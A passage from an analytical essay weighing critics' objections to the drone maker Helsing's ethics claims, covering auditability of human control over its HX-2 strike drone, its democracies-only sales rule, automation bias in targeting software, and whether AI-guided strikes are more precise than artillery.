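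A binding protocol could still remove the exception that Brünjes described. A state can leave the convention with a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Germany therefore could not drop the rule in the middle of a full-scale war, even if the rule had become too great a disadvantage. It could leave before a war, as Lithuania left the treaty banning cluster munitions in March 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

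## How do critics read Helsing's ethics claims?

Critics' best-supported objection to Helsing's ethics claims is that outsiders cannot check them. Their statements about the company's motives depend more on inference. Other people, including Scherf, complain that Europe is too cautious about military AI.

### A limit that outsiders cannot check

The Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an antimilitarist research group in Tübingen, has criticised Helsing by name in several articles. Marischka (2025) argues in *The New Spirit* that it is unclear how far humans take part in the critical decisions of the drones Germany is buying, if only because officials had classified the manufacturers and models. He adds that a software update could change the human's role at any time, apparently without political control and presumably without the Bundeswehr's either.

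The point about secrecy is partly out of date, because the contracts with Helsing and its competitor Stark Defence are now public. The point about updates is stronger. IMI's *Beispiel „Drohnenwall“* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Helsing updated its drones' software about once a week, and warns that nobody will be able to trace whether an update shifts the balance between human control and autonomy. Such a shift is technically possible, by Brünjes's account. But Marischka offers no evidence that updates bypass the Bundeswehr.

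In *Dedication To Mission*, the ethics text on its website, Helsing writes that its internal ethics processes must provide accountability "both at the time and historically". If Helsing follows this rule, it has records that an auditor could read, but it has not published any.

Other companies make similarly vague ethics claims. *Taming the Killer Robot*, which is about corporate ethics codes in general, describes how Google wrote a code for military AI after the dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. The code never committed Google to a fixed set of requirements, and other companies' codes were no stricter. Afina (2023) accepts in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment* that defence technology companies have to keep some secrets, but warns that too much secrecy puts them beyond democratic control.

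An audit could settle much of this without making the code public. An auditor could load the software that Helsing delivers, cut the link before confirmation and check that the drone turns back every time. They could also find out who can change this behaviour and check that drones at the front run the same version. Helsing could keep the confirmation check in a small separate program that ordinary updates could not alter, so that auditors would not have to repeat the full test after every weekly update.

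A published rule would achieve less, because Helsing could still abandon it. But customers, staff and members of parliament could tell if it did.

*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), from the German parliament's research service, lists criteria that an auditor could use. They are close to those Moyes proposed for meaningful human control. The paper also has separate sections on lost data links and on swarms.

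Journalists disagree about what the study means for the HX-2. Monroy thinks it casts doubt on whether Germany can lawfully use its new loitering munitions. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, replies that the study is about lethal autonomous weapons in general, and that the Bundeswehr's drones look comparatively unproblematic by its standards. Wiegold is right that the study is not a verdict on the HX-2, but its section on lost links is still relevant to a drone that can finish an attack without a link.

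Governments are partly to blame for the vagueness because they have yet to agree on rules of their own. Marxsen (2026) writes in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that human control still needs a more precise definition, and wants Germany to push for international rules.

### Ethics as advertising

IMI also suspects a commercial purpose, writing that the industry's insistence on speed, combined with its ideology of AI, mainly serves to enrich companies and escape control. IMI is criticising defence start-ups in general here, and more for their talk of speed than of ethics. But Helsing's own statements suggest that talking about ethics is useful to the company too.

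Helsing writes that it is proud that ethics comes up in nearly every job interview. According to Ukrinform, Scherf said the conviction that Europe's democracies are under attack had "helped attract amazing talent". The company has hired senior staff from Meta and Palantir. Contrary Research reports that Torsten Reil, another founder, recalled the Google employees who protested in 2018 against working for the Pentagon, and asked who would do such work if the best Google engineers refused. A company that wants to hire such engineers needs an answer to their objections.

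Plural, an investment firm that backs Helsing, uses similar language, praising its team for bringing the "highest ethical standards" to the defence of democracy. The same phrase appeared on Helsing's home page. Enders, writing for IMI, says raising venture capital is among the biggest challenges for defence start-ups because many European funds and investors had held back. Some musicians left Spotify in 2025 because its founder, Daniel Ek, had invested in Helsing. They objected to AI weapons in general and said little about how much the HX-2 decides by itself.

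These statements show that Helsing benefits from talking about ethics, but not that it is insincere, and no audit could establish its founders' motives. The promise that a human makes the decision may even restrain the company. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after the protests, and engineers who joined Helsing because of this promise could put similar pressure on their employer. They would first have to learn that the rule had changed, which is another reason to publish the rule.

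### Selling only to democracies

Helsing says that it sells only to democracies. According to Contrary Research, Helsing first used the Economist's Democracy Index to decide which countries qualified. The index scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture. Contrary Research reports that the index fell short for Helsing's purpose because it did not settle borderline cases or measure the moral standards a country holds itself to in war.

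Ukraine is a borderline case, which the index classed as a "hybrid regime", below its two grades of democracy, in every edition from 2021 to 2024. Applied strictly, the index would have ruled out the only country known to have used Helsing's strike drones in combat. There are good reasons to treat a country defending itself against invasion differently, but deciding to do so requires judgement beyond any score.

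Helsing now has "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for assessing potential customers, but it has not published the criteria. It says many decisions are straightforward and others need more context. The founders make the final decisions, but Contrary Research quotes the aim of the ethics workshops as getting "everyone to contribute to the decision process".

Even with a perfect list of democracies, we would know little about how their armies use the drone. One democracy might require its operators to study each target for 20 seconds, while another lets them approve ten targets at once. Eckert reports that in some recent American attacks on Iran and Israeli attacks on Gaza, humans only ordered the attack, while target selection and the attack itself were automated. The index classed both the United States and Israel as flawed democracies.

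In *Vor der Beschaffungsentscheidung*, Pflüger (2026) criticises the German government for planning to buy the HX-2 without ethical criteria for its use. Such criteria were central to the debate about armed drones in 2020 and 2021 and, in his view, helped to legitimise buying the drones. The Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026) summarises the government's position that armed uncrewed systems are subject to the same international and constitutional law as other weapons. This position does not address Pflüger's call for ethical criteria.

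In *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?* (2026), the campaign group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst objects that the drones are purely offensive weapons, while Germany's constitution allows the Bundeswehr to be used only for defence. This objection is weaker, because an army can use attack drones to destroy tanks that have invaded its country.

Helsing presents democratic control as the purpose of its work, and Tallis likewise left decisions about use to armed forces and governments. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it means the sales rule is not evidence of human control over a particular attack.

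The rule could be more effective if Helsing stopped updating the drones of a customer that ceased to be a democracy. Helsing has not said whether it would do this. If it did, the dependence on the manufacturer that Marischka criticises would become a safeguard. Publishing the criteria would show how Helsing chooses customers, but finding out what they do with the drones would require records of actual attacks.

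### Decisions before the decision

Scherf says that AI takes over reconnaissance and leaves soldiers free to decide. Critics reply that whoever sorts the information also influences the decision, as Kaspersen argued against Tallis. In the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Expertin*, the AI expert Jutta Weber goes further and criticizes AI weapons in general, warning that algorithms represent a complex reality poorly and yet decide about people's lives. She thinks such weapons can hardly be used ethically and calls for clear limits.

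Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a farmyard for three hours. A soldier who watched all the footage would see children helping to unload an army truck at noon. If the software shows the operator only a recent picture of the truck, correctly classified, the operator may conclude that no civilians are nearby. The operator still makes the decision, but without having seen footage that might have changed it.

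Ranking targets has a similar effect. If the software lists 20 vehicles by military value and the crew has three drones, the crew will probably start with the first three, though the fourth might be nearly as valuable and much farther from any house.

Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who described the responsibility gap, also warns about AI weapons in general. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he predicts that people will hand more and more targeting decisions to machines unless others band together to stop it. But he doubts that the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because people had chosen its target, a petrol station. He compares it to Ukrainian drones that, when jamming cuts their link, chase a target someone has already designated. By this reasoning, his warning applies less to the HX-2's final dive than to software that proposes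 targets.

Research on automation bias supports these critics' point, and Helsing partly concedes it in its ethics text. Requiring a human to decide would not answer their objection, because they accept that a human decides but doubt how freely that person does so. Researchers could test the objection by showing the same recorded footage to two groups of trained operators, one with Helsing's software and one without, and comparing how many of the civilians each group notices.

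### The complaint that Europe is too cautious

At the 2025 press day, Scherf complained about European caution and called for technology that achieves 10 or 100 times more than the resources put into it. Ukrinform does not report him naming any limit on the HX-2 that he wanted to lift, so his complaint is compatible with keeping the operator's confirmation.

IMI disputes his premise. It argues that superior technology helped the United States win quickly in Iraq in 2003, but that the victory later became a strategic defeat. It also argues that numbers and recruits are deciding the war in Ukraine. This is a fair warning against expecting AI to win wars, but a drone that gets through jamming can still help an army short of soldiers.

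Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology who also runs an AI consultancy, makes a more specific case against strict limits. In *We Must Not Tie Our Own Hands* (Schindlbeck, 2026), an interview about military AI in general, he argues that some opponents will ignore any restrictions, so they would hold back only Western armies. He also argues that a system that needs continuous approval becomes useless when an enemy jams it.

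But Glauner also says that humans must define the targets and carry out the legal assessment before the system acts by itself. The HX-2 already works much like this when an operator confirms a target. His argument is therefore mainly against requiring a link until impact, and Helsing has no such requirement. It would support more autonomy if "defining a target" could mean naming a whole class, such as army trucks, but he does not make this clear in the interview.

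Schindlbeck also raised mandatory kill switches, which the head of Arx Robotics said had made drones in Ukraine vulnerable. The degree of vulnerability depends on the design. A jammer cannot trigger a kill switch that requires a coded command, though it can block the command. But if a drone stops whenever it loses the signal, as the HX-2 does before confirmation, any strong jammer can stop it. Helsing's restraint therefore has a military disadvantage, although nobody has published how many attacks fail because of it.

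### Are AI-guided strikes more precise than artillery?

Scherf defends AI weapons partly by arguing that they are more precise. According to osna.fm, he called traditional artillery comparatively "blind" and said that AI targets more precisely than people under pressure. The claim about artillery is easier to support than the claim about people.

Suppose half of a gun's unguided shells land within 100 m of the aim point. If they scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share landing within 10 m is:

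1 − 0.5^((10 ÷ 100)²) ≈ 0.007

The crew would have to fire about 145 shells on average to land one that close. A drone that reached its target in 40% of flights would need two or three attempts. Its 4 kg payload is also much lighter than a standard 155 mm shell, which weighs about 45 kg.

But artillery crews can use a reconnaissance drone to correct their aim, and guided shells can land within a few metres when satellite navigation works. Much of the HX-2's advantage comes from its camera and small warhead, which a drone flown by hand can have too. The table shows which comparisons would test the claims about precision.

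| Claim | Fair comparison | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Drones are more precise than artillery | HX-2s and guns supported by a reconnaissance drone, against similar targets | Distance from the target for every impact, including crashes, and civilians within the danger area |
| AI is more precise than people under pressure | HX-2s with AI assistance and the same drones flown by hand | Civilian vehicles hit, military vehicles missed and attacks called off |
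| Greater precision protects civilians | Comparable periods of fighting with and without the drones | Civilian casualties and the total number of attacks |

Pflüger quotes a report in Die Welt that about 40% of one Ukrainian unit's missions ended in hits or near misses. Nearly a fifth of the drones crashed at launch or were lost to jamming or technical faults, and about 15% were shot down or had faulty target tracking. The available combat figures show how reliable the drones were, but not where the other warheads landed or whether they endangered civilians.

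Helsing told Bloomberg the first officially documented hit rate was encouraging and that it was confident its test results would carry over to combat. Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reports that the members of parliament responsible for defence spending saw no risk to the German purchase despite the critical coverage, which shows political support but doesn't show that the drones are accurate.

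A useful trial would have to be much larger than those reported so far. The US Army exercise in Lithuania, for example, used 17 HX-2s. Suppose artillery endangered civilian dummies in 5% of attacks and the HX-2 in 1%. Testers would need roughly 280 attacks with each weapon for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

IMI counters that the growing use of AI and autonomous weapons has not decisively reduced the proportion of civilians among the victims of recent wars. It gives no figures, and the proportion also depends on whom armies choose to attack. But greater precision in each attack does not guarantee less harm overall. If artillery harms civilians in 5 of 100 attacks and drones in 1 of 100, an army that attacks ten times as often with drones will harm civilians in twice as many attacks.

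Even a large, favourable trial would not persuade some opponents. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark distinguishes people who judge autonomous weapons by their results from those who believe that only humans can make moral decisions. For the second group, evidence that the HX-2 is precise could support letting it carry out an attack that a person has confirmed, but not letting it choose whom to attack.
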